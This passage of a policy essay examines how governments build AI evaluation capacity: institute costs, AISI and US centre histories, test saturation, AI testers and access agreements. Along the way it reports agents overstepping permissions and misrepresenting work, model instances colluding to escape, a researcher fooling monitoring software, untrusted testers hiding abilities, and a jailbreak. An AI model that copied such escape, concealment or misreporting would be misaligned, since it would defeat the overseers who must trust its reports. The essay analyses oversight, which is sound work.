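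The argument therefore can't show which of these to fund first. Suppose two programmes need the same fifty specialists and would bring the same benefit if they succeeded, but one has a 5% chance of success and the other 20%. Both easily pass the test, yet a government that staffs the less promising programme gives up three quarters of the benefit it could have expected. Even an almost unlimited budget would not remove this choice, because specialists are scarce. Winter and Bullock themselves report that the EU and the US both struggle to fill their AI posts.

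A more serious problem arises if the measure can do harm, because higher stakes make the harm larger too. Take the worked example, multiply the gains and the losses from false reassurance by a thousand, and leave the cost alone:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes | +85 | −17 | +23.8 |
| Stakes 1,000 times higher | +94,990 | −7,010 | +33,790 |

The cost of 10 no longer matters, as Winter and Bullock would predict. The claim that building is worthwhile on average becomes much stronger, but the claim that it is worthwhile at every speed now fails by thousands instead of by 17. Building is worthwhile in a fast takeoff only if the gain at that speed exceeds the harm, and the amount of money at stake doesn't determine whether it does.

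Winter and Bullock partly allow for this by warning against counterproductive interventions and applying their argument only to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. With that condition, they have a good case that governments should not reject a useful testing institute because of its price, but somebody still has to show that the institute would be useful on balance.

### Objections from opponents and supporters of strict regulation

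Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and leave the rest largely to voluntary standards. They can point to nuclear power, where Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation arguably caused many deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels. Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will eventually regulate it, and an unprepared government is likely to do so harshly or incompetently.

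The reply works only for readers who expect AI to become that powerful. It also shows that governments need competence, but doesn't show that they need new powers. Some sceptics of regulation agree that governments need competence. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes requiring government approval for new models, supports CAISI's voluntary evaluations.

Advocates of strict regulation make the opposite complaint. Some would ban the riskiest research, and others would require developers to prove that a system is safe before building or releasing it. Winter and Bullock doubt that legislators can write good rules so early. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model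 built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill.

They also argue that supporters of strict rules should want evaluation capacity. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe's precautionary approach will produce rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. This is a strong point, since a government that requires proof of safety needs people who can judge the proof.

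It does not answer Barnett's concern about timing. Avoiding strict rules now keeps some options open, such as choosing better rules later, but lets others expire. A government that spends three years learning to test models may find that dangerous ones are already available for anyone to download. It could then use its evaluation capacity to understand the danger, but that capacity would not give it a way to respond.

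Winter and Bullock's last argument is that their proposals are politically realistic, whereas a treaty banning frontier AI development or a moratorium on building data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They made that prediction in April 2026, and by August it looked less safe. IFP reported that New York had paused permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centres and that fourteen states were considering moratoriums. These are state measures, and people oppose data centres for many reasons besides fear of AI, but the measures make strict regulation look more achievable than Winter and Bullock thought. They also fit the warning in both documents that governments without better options may resort to crude ones.

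### The overuse objection

A government that becomes able to intervene may intervene too often. Winter and Bullock describe this as regulators receiving a hammer and "hallucinat[ing] nails". They consider the objection legitimate, and Bullock concedes that nobody can promise governments will never abuse new authorities. But they argue that keeping regulators incompetent is a poor safeguard, and that elected bodies (Congress and the White House in the US) should supervise them instead. They add that powers to test models and hire experts are not easily abused, and they deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals.

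A case from June 2026 tests this answer. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and even cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Tech Policy Press traces the order to a few frenzied days after Amazon's chief executive passed on a researcher's discovery of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Anthropic pointed out that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on the market for months. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

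The government needed no new powers to issue the order, because it already had export controls. Winter and Bullock expect better-informed governments to be less heavy-handed, and a trusted tester might have quickly established whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. But the US already had a testing centre, and that did not prevent the order. The case also shows a weakness in relying on the White House for supervision, since the administration itself may overreach.

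Later events suggest that testing and permission are hard to keep separate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that the model had abilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models without publishing it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that the framework was voluntary in name only.

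If developers can't release a model without a good test result, the tester has a power that no legislature gave it. The James Madison Institute fears that the conditions for release would expand from one administration to the next, beginning with safeguards against cyberattacks and ending with demands that a model agree with federal policy. Fortune (2026) reports that when the Commerce Department restored access to Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, a standard vague enough to justify such demands. Legislators could reduce this risk by separating the tester from the officials who restrict models and by requiring those officials to publish their reasons.

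Winter and Bullock also consider governments that might use their control over AI to entrench themselves or punish opponents. They can imagine an agency's skill at safety evaluation contributing to a bad outcome, but judge this "quite unlikely". Their judgement is reasonable for that danger, because knowing what a model can do gives a government far less power than controlling the model. However, they are describing an agency that is "extremely good" at evaluation. A new institute will probably fall well below that standard in its first years, when it is more likely to reassure people wrongly, occupy specialists who could do more good elsewhere, or depend on the developers it is supposed to examine.

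## How long capacity takes to build and how fast it goes out of date

The British and American institutes, which both date from 2023, have the longest records, and neither record suggests that a government could assemble a competent institute in a few weeks. If a government could do that, it would lose very little by waiting until a takeoff began.

### AISI's first three years

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one specialist in frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had over 50 years of combined experience in the field, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years. The taskforce became AISI in November.

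In February 2024, almost eight months after the start, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. By May it had just over 30 (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024), and it published its first results, from tests of models that were already public. In November 2024, after 17 months, *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reported that AISI could run several testing exercises at once. It had evaluated 16 models in its first year as an institute. For the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) gives totals of more than 30 models and over 100 technical staff.

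Money and promises of access came quickly. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank comparison, records an initial investment of over £100 million and a commitment to keep AISI's yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. By September 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had all promised deep access to their models.

Hiring probably took longer than the tests. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because pay had risen sharply and the top companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. Ilott and Leung put the work on the tests at thousands of hours. Working full time, 23 people can do 10,000 hours of work in about three months, but recruiting the 23 took nearly eight months.

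AISI also had the prime minister's personal backing and could operate like a start-up, advantages that many institutes would lack. CFG found that the EU AI Office, which grew out of an existing bureaucracy, still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The UK institute had made senior research hires within 81 days of appointing its leader, and the US institute within 74. Singapore also reused an existing body, yet it was soon testing a frontier model.

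An institute that started today could copy existing software and methods, an advantage AISI didn't have. Ilott and Leung recall that there was "no playbook" for what such an institute should be. AISI has since released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. A new institute would still have to recruit its own staff, which was the step that held AISI back.

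### The US centre's changes of name and leadership

The US centre has had less money and been much less stable. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and by early 2025 it had agreements to test leading developers' models before release. It also had a weakness common to new institutions: virtually all its staff were on probation, the period after hiring when federal employees are easiest to fire, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*.

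On the first day of the second Trump administration, a White House memo suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. A month later, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described plans to dismiss 497 of them at NIST. The institute survived, but Frazier expected the episode to deter experts who were considering government work. Hyperdimensional argued that closing the institute would make no sense, because the administration would have to replace it almost immediately.

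In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the US government. Its leadership then changed repeatedly. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of getting it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had discovered that Burns used to work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

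NIST's director has been acting head since then. By November the centre had become CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The Burns case is relevant to any government that wants to build capacity quickly, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that make them. AISI recruited its research director from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI. A government that rules out such people will have fewer conflicts of interest, but it will take longer to build a team.

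### What Congress has offered and what the centre would need

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in statute, which it still lacked. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because it wasn't yet possible to know how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

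IFP estimated the cost by listing the duties that the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre and working out how many staff each would need. It arrived at 184 people and about $84 million a year. It assumed about $350,000 per person, including benefits and running costs, which comes to $64 million. It then added 10% for other overheads, making about $71 million, and 18% of that sum for outside contracts and computing.

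| Annual budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | up to 10 |
| Actual funding in 2026, including a federal loan | about 15 |
| House Science Committee bill | 20 |
| IFP's minimal version of the centre | 26 |
| President's request for 2027 | 27 |
| AISI, from ABC News's comparison | about 80 |
| IFP's fully equipped version | 84 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 |

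The committee's bill would therefore double the centre's appropriation but leave it short of IFP's minimal version, which could run basic evaluations but would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. IFP later called $84 million and 184 staff a minimum in its response to the employees' letter, because managing a response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more.

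IFP's estimate also leaves only about $6 million a year for computing. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls for dedicated high-security computing facilities. It estimates that the enlarged centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. If the government wants to hold the weights of the most dangerous models itself, the FAS figures are more realistic, and construction would lengthen the lead time.

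Even with a larger budget, a team would take time to grow. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic, with pay that tops out around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer. AISI had ample money and strong political support and still took almost three years to pass 100 technical staff, so a fully funded US centre would probably take about as long to reach 184.

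IFP recounts that in the spring of 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, but the example does suggest that a government without enough capacity needs much longer to build expertise than to set up a task force or call a meeting.

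### How quickly tests stop being informative

Many of the tests an institute builds soon become useless, and building early would make less sense if everything else it built did too. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve every environment in it and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

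FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, lasted a little longer. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

Both benchmarks measure general ability, but Astra's perfect results on ExploitBench and AISI's Zero Energy network show that tests of dangerous abilities can saturate too. A saturated test can no longer measure how much further the best models have gone, but it can still show when weaker models catch up. For example, a government could run last year's cyber tests on open-weight models to find out when they acquire a dangerous ability.

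IFP assumes in its budget that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the centre can build most of them at the start and then move the builders to other work. Developing evaluations and standards is the largest of the centre's four main areas of work, at $24.6 million a year. If tests last only months, the builders can't move on, and running the centre will cost more than IFP estimates.

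If tests like Zero Energy, which took five months to build, stay informative for eight months, AISI has to start each replacement about three months after finishing the last test. If AI progress then doubled its pace, a test would stay informative for about four months, less time than it takes to build. Tests vary, and a hard enough one would last longer, but a government can't stockpile tests in 2026 for a takeoff in 2029.

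### What lasts longer than the tests

Other parts of evaluation capacity keep their value for years. AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and independent evaluators were using it in November 2026, several model generations later. Secure facilities should last at least as long, because a room that protects one model's weights can protect the next model's. Working relationships with developers also carry over, though they can fail suddenly, as when AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026.

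Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI's technical staff its most critical asset. People who have tested a dozen models know where tests tend to go wrong, how much effort it takes to draw out a model's full ability, and whom to call at each company. These skills go out of date slowly, and people who are testing new models keep learning.

Staff also leave, and the evidence on how often is patchy. David Krueger helped set up the British taskforce and returned to academia after six months. AISI announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, and by February had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating". In the US, ABC News mentions departures without giving a number, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials. Losing three such people would matter far more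 at a small centre than at one with IFP's 184 staff.

Even moderate turnover makes capacity expensive to maintain. If specialists stayed for two years on average, an institute of 100 would have to hire 50 a year to stay the same size. A government that builds early therefore commits itself to continuous recruitment, and if it stops hiring, it could lose much of the team within a few years.

### Could AI systems do the testing when the time comes?

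Someone who favours waiting could accept all of this and still argue that future institutes will need fewer people. Hyperdimensional suggested in early 2025 that AI systems were in some ways already building evaluations, and that it might one day be possible to build them "on the fly". If so, a government could rent a thousand AI testers in the first week of a takeoff, and the testers would improve as the models did.

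Much of evaluation work suits AI. It involves writing tasks, programming environments, trying different setups to find the one that brings out a model's full ability, and reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or guessed. Most of this is programming and reading, which models do quickly and cheaply. Models can also do some of the research behind evaluations. IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

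Other parts of the work will not speed up as much. AISI runs studies resembling clinical trials, in which novices or students attempt potentially harmful tasks with and without a model's help. These studies take as long as the participants need. Tests for biological or nuclear risks depend on specialists in other agencies, some of whose knowledge is secret. Somebody also has to persuade developers to hand over their models, agree with officials on what would count as dangerous, and explain the results to a minister who has to act on them. A minister is unlikely to delay a major release based only on the assessment of an AI system that nobody in the department has worked with.

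#### The trouble with untrusted testers

Anyone who uses AI models to test other models also has to decide which ones to trust. An older model with a good record may be too weak to draw out a new model's full ability or to notice that it is hiding something. A model as capable as the one under test may share its faults, especially if it comes from the same developer. IFP notes that in the Hugging Face incident, several instances of OpenAI's models worked together to escape. Evaluators therefore can't assume that one model will report another.

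Whether an AI tester can be trusted matters less when a test produces proof. If the tester gets a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden file, people can check the file. If the tester reports that the model failed, people have no similar proof to check, and the tester may have made a poor attempt or concealed a success. Untrusted AI testers are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

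People can check some of the work by sampling. Suppose an AI tester summarises 10,000 transcripts and gets 1% of them wrong. If people reread 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At an hour per transcript, nine people could finish in a week. But a tester that was hiding a dangerous ability might need to falsify only one summary, and the chance that a sample of 300 would include it is only 3%. People can also plant a hidden ability in a model and see whether the tester finds it, or compare testers from rival developers.

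All these checks need people who understand testing well enough to design them and who have practised on models that are not yet dangerous. AI testers could greatly reduce the number of people an institute needs and help it replace tests as fast as they go out of date. That possibility is a good reason not to hire hundreds of test builders now. But an institute would still need an experienced team, which is the part of its capacity that AISI took longest to build.

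### The lead time and the cost of waiting

Judging by AISI's record, a well-funded government with strong political support needs about eight months to begin testing models before release and about 17 months to run several exercises at once. Copying existing tools might shorten these times, while weak political support or slow hiring would lengthen them. A government that started building capacity only after a fast takeoff began would have nothing ready before the takeoff ended.

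In a slow takeoff, the loss from starting late depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In the earlier worked example, with a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, waiting was the better choice only if a late start still captured about 75% of the gain. Suppose the gain accrues evenly throughout the takeoff and the government starts building on the first day. To capture 75%, the takeoff would have to last more than about two and a half years if the lead time is eight months, and more than five and a half years if it is 17 months. In a takeoff of exactly one year, the government would capture a third of the gain with the eight-month lead time and none with the 17-month lead time.

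The gain probably would not build up evenly. If most of the danger came near the end, when models were most capable, a late start would lose less than this. But no government is likely to recognise a takeoff on its first day, and each month it spends unsure adds to the lead time.

These figures support starting before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be, but not building everything at once. The core team, its relationships with developers and any secure facility it needs should come first, because they take longest to create and last longest. Test sets can come later, because they go out of date quickly and AI systems will probably make them cheaper. AISI began testing models before release with 23 researchers. By IFP's formula, a team of that size costs about $10 million a year, which is roughly what Congress already gives CAISI. For the US, keeping a good team together under a permanent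 director may therefore be more urgent than paying for a much larger one.

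## Access agreements between developers and testers

Even an experienced testing team can do little until a developer grants it access. An access agreement is a voluntary or legal arrangement that lets an outside tester examine a developer's models or internal information. Its terms determine how much the tester can learn, how quickly, and whether anyone can revoke that access.

### Levels of access

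| What the tester can reach | What the tester can establish | What the tester may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Whether ordinary users can get dangerous help | Abilities that safeguards hide |
| An unreleased model with its safeguards off | What the model can do with the prompts and tools tried | Abilities that need better elicitation |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a failure was a refusal, a poor effort or a real inability | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
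| Answer probabilities, and the right to train the model further | Rare answers, and abilities that a little training brings out | Concealment that shows up only inside the model |
| The weights and the activity inside the model | Signs that the model is hiding something | Other models the company runs |
| Internal models and company records | How the company uses AI itself, and whether staff follow its safety rules | Whatever the company conceals |

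*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as letting a tester only send queries and read the model's answers, with or without its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them.

Black-box access is enough to show that a model is dangerous, and AISI needed nothing more for its Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra. But black-box access is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who collects 500 answers has only a 39% chance of seeing one. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability the model assigns to each fragment of text and calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

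Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. If a small amount of training brings out a dangerous ability, someone who stole the model could probably do the same. White-box access lets testers search inside a model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Researchers have done this with open models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed one as of January 2026.

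Short testing periods limit what testers can learn, whatever access they have. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can usually find only the obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Deeper access makes up for some of the lost time. For example, testers who can see answer probabilities need fewer samples to get a precise result. But backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, are very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who knows exactly what data the developer used.

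None of this tells a tester much about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see incident reports, decision logs and records of computing use as well, and to interview staff. Computing records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and decision logs show whether managers followed the release rules they had published. The paper describes four levels of assurance and gives very rough costs:

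- A limited audit takes weeks, costs $300,000–600,000 and largely takes the company's word.
- A moderate one takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, so they can catch carelessness and selective reporting.
- The two highest levels involve continuous monitoring and might cost several million dollars a year. They are meant to catch deliberate deception, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

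### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The four companies gave METR more non-public information than any earlier external evaluation had involved. Each shared its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning, and told METR about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

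METR studied whether these agents were able to start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely overstepped their permissions or misrepresented their work to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

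METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence required inside access. The companies gave METR details of their models' architecture, which showed that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Monitoring the written reasoning was therefore likely to work, and no number of queries could have established this as firmly. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher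 almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes, which suggests that the same attack would be very hard for a model that has to plan in writing.

The publication terms were weaker than the access terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact or anonymise anything about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the report's conclusions. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to those conclusions, apart from cases it noted.

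A company could also leave at any time before approving its information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. This matters more than the redactions because the companies that stay to the end are likely to be those that find their private reports acceptable, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgements.

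The pilot showed that rival companies would give the same outside tester access to their internal models at the same time. METR ran a second exercise from August to October, which included the study of accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic heavily redacted that study, which shows that the generous terms offered in the spring did not become standard.

### The 2026 dispute over AISI's access

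METR's access depended on the companies. AISI discovered in the autumn that its own access also depended on a foreign government.

The US government had been taking control of access for months. In June it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations and did not give it to AISI.

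On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would reportedly not get to test these models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls this the second blow to the institute that month. On 24 September Politico reported that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

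On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

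The usual figure for the interruption is 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI went without access for longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

The American position was defensible. A government that learns of a model with new hacking abilities has good reason to repair its own systems before more people can use the model, and it may consider a few weeks' delay for an ally acceptable. But AISI had no way to object. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot legally compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could change this. Even a British law might not have been enough, since an American company could then have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

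Permission to test a model is a weak option if others can withdraw it. The seller of a call option on a share can't cancel the contract when the share price rises. AISI's access was closer to an option that the seller can cancel at any time, and a seller is most likely to cancel when the option is most valuable. New dangerous abilities make a government more eager to test a model, but they also make the developer and its home government more reluctant to share it.

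An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an institute wants to test 12 models in a year. Testing each of 11 ordinary models is worth 1, and testing the one alarming model is worth 89, for a total of 100. If permission arrives 90% of the time for the ordinary models but only 50% of the time for the alarming one, the institute gets access in about 87% of cases. The expected value of that access is

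11 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 89 = 54.4

or only 54% of the total. An institute's record of access in ordinary times therefore overstates how useful the access will be in an emergency.

Having several testers in different positions reduces the risk. METR evaluated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary the day it launched. METR is American, and the White House request concerned the British institute. The protection is only partial, because METR would presumably need Anthropic's permission to pass on anything confidential. A government has less evaluation capacity than its budget suggests if it relies on one institute with one source of permission.

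### Voluntary arrangements and legal duties

A legal duty to provide access is harder to withdraw than an access agreement, but most of the new laws on frontier AI only require companies to publish or report information and don't require them to give outsiders access to models.

| Arrangement | Binding? | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AISI and CAISSI (named CAISI until autumn 2026) | No | Models, often before release |
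| METR's risk assessments | No | Internal models, reasoning and company information |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | No | Government tests of hacking ability, on unpublished terms |
| EU Code of Practice | On companies that sign | Access for external evaluators, usually for at least 20 business days |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days |
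| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Independent annual audits, from 2028 |

The American framework resulted from an executive order of 2 June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed it by the August deadline. It covers cybersecurity tests, which developers can decline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had still not released it by 10 September. Keeping the terms secret is harder to defend than keeping the test questions secret, since developers who knew the questions could train models to pass. Without the terms, outsiders can't judge whether government testers get enough time and access to support a reassuring result,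 and another country can't copy the arrangement.

The EU comes closest to giving outside testers a right of access. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues think the minimum is black-box access before release, including access to the model's reasoning and to versions without safeguards. The 20 business days are about four times as long as evaluators had for the two Sonnet models.

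One exception in the code lets a company go without external evaluators if it has searched for qualified ones and found none. A shortage of testers would therefore weaken the right of access, which is a reason to build evaluation capacity before anyone needs it. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need, including to source code. That power does not depend on a company's goodwill or on whether it has signed the code.

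In the US, the state laws mainly require disclosure. New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information that a company wants to hide. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but they can lawfully answer that none were. At the federal level, the president's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This rule also requires developers to inform the government but doesn't give it access to the models.

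Disclosure is still useful to testers, who can compare what a company publishes with what they find. It is less useful after an incident. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator called in at that point can typically query the model and observe its behaviour, but needs the company's cooperation for anything deeper. If the company has to report the incident within 72 hours, the regulator learns where to look but does not gain access to the logs.

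Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors have to see internal records, so the law should give outsiders access that the California and New York laws do not. How much it adds to evaluation capacity will depend on the scope of the audits. Auditors who only check whether a company followed its own published framework might never need to test a model.

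### Which agreements would survive a fast takeoff

Suppose a takeoff lasts 60 days. METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, 92 days after the assessment window opened, so a similar exercise that began on the first day of the takeoff would finish about a month after the takeoff ended. The EU's 20 business days would take up nearly half of the takeoff, and a 17-day interruption would take up more than a quarter. A company's annual audit would have roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within the 60 days. New York's 72-hour reports would arrive in time, but only after an incident.

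The trigger for testing is as much of a problem as the pace. AISI and CAISI mostly test models that a developer is about to release. In a fast takeoff, the most important models may be those doing AI research inside the company, which might not release any of them before the takeoff ends. An agreement that applies only to releases would then never take effect. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than single-model assessments at release for judging the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Periodic assessments are a sensible approach, but even quarterly ones could miss a 60-day takeoff entirely.

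A few changes to the terms would help.

With standing access to internal models, testers would be able to use each new model as soon as the company's own staff began using it widely, without a new negotiation, and could run automated tests on the first day. The companies in METR's pilot shared the best internal models they had at the time. This was a large step beyond testing at release, but it covered only one month.

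Background checks, confidentiality agreements and secure computers for testers can each take weeks to arrange, but a company can arrange them all before anything alarming happens. METR has now tested the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has some experience of letting an outsider look for weaknesses in its safeguards. The clearance should also cover any AI systems the testers use, because without them a small team could not read the output of several new models a week.

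Access agreements can set fixed response times. A company might promise to answer technical questions within 24 hours and decide on redactions within 48. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick independent mediation of disputes, and suggest that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. If testers could publicly disclose refusals, a company would have little to gain by delaying.

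If a company had to give 90 days' public notice before withdrawing, the agreement would outlast a 60-day takeoff, and the company could not leave silently. The notice requirement could not override an order from the company's government, so Britain would also need Washington to promise that any American review would run alongside AISI's tests, not before them.

Standing access creates a security risk because every outsider with a login is another person a thief can target. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to some AI models. The models were already public, but the theft showed that attackers do target testers.

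Most useful access does not require the developer to hand over a copy of the model. Testers can work on the company's premises, or send queries through a monitored connection that never exposes the weights. White-box access is harder to protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried a secure computing environment that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, a standing agreement could reasonably give testers black-box access to every major internal model, along with some grey-box tools, and allow access to the weights only on site.

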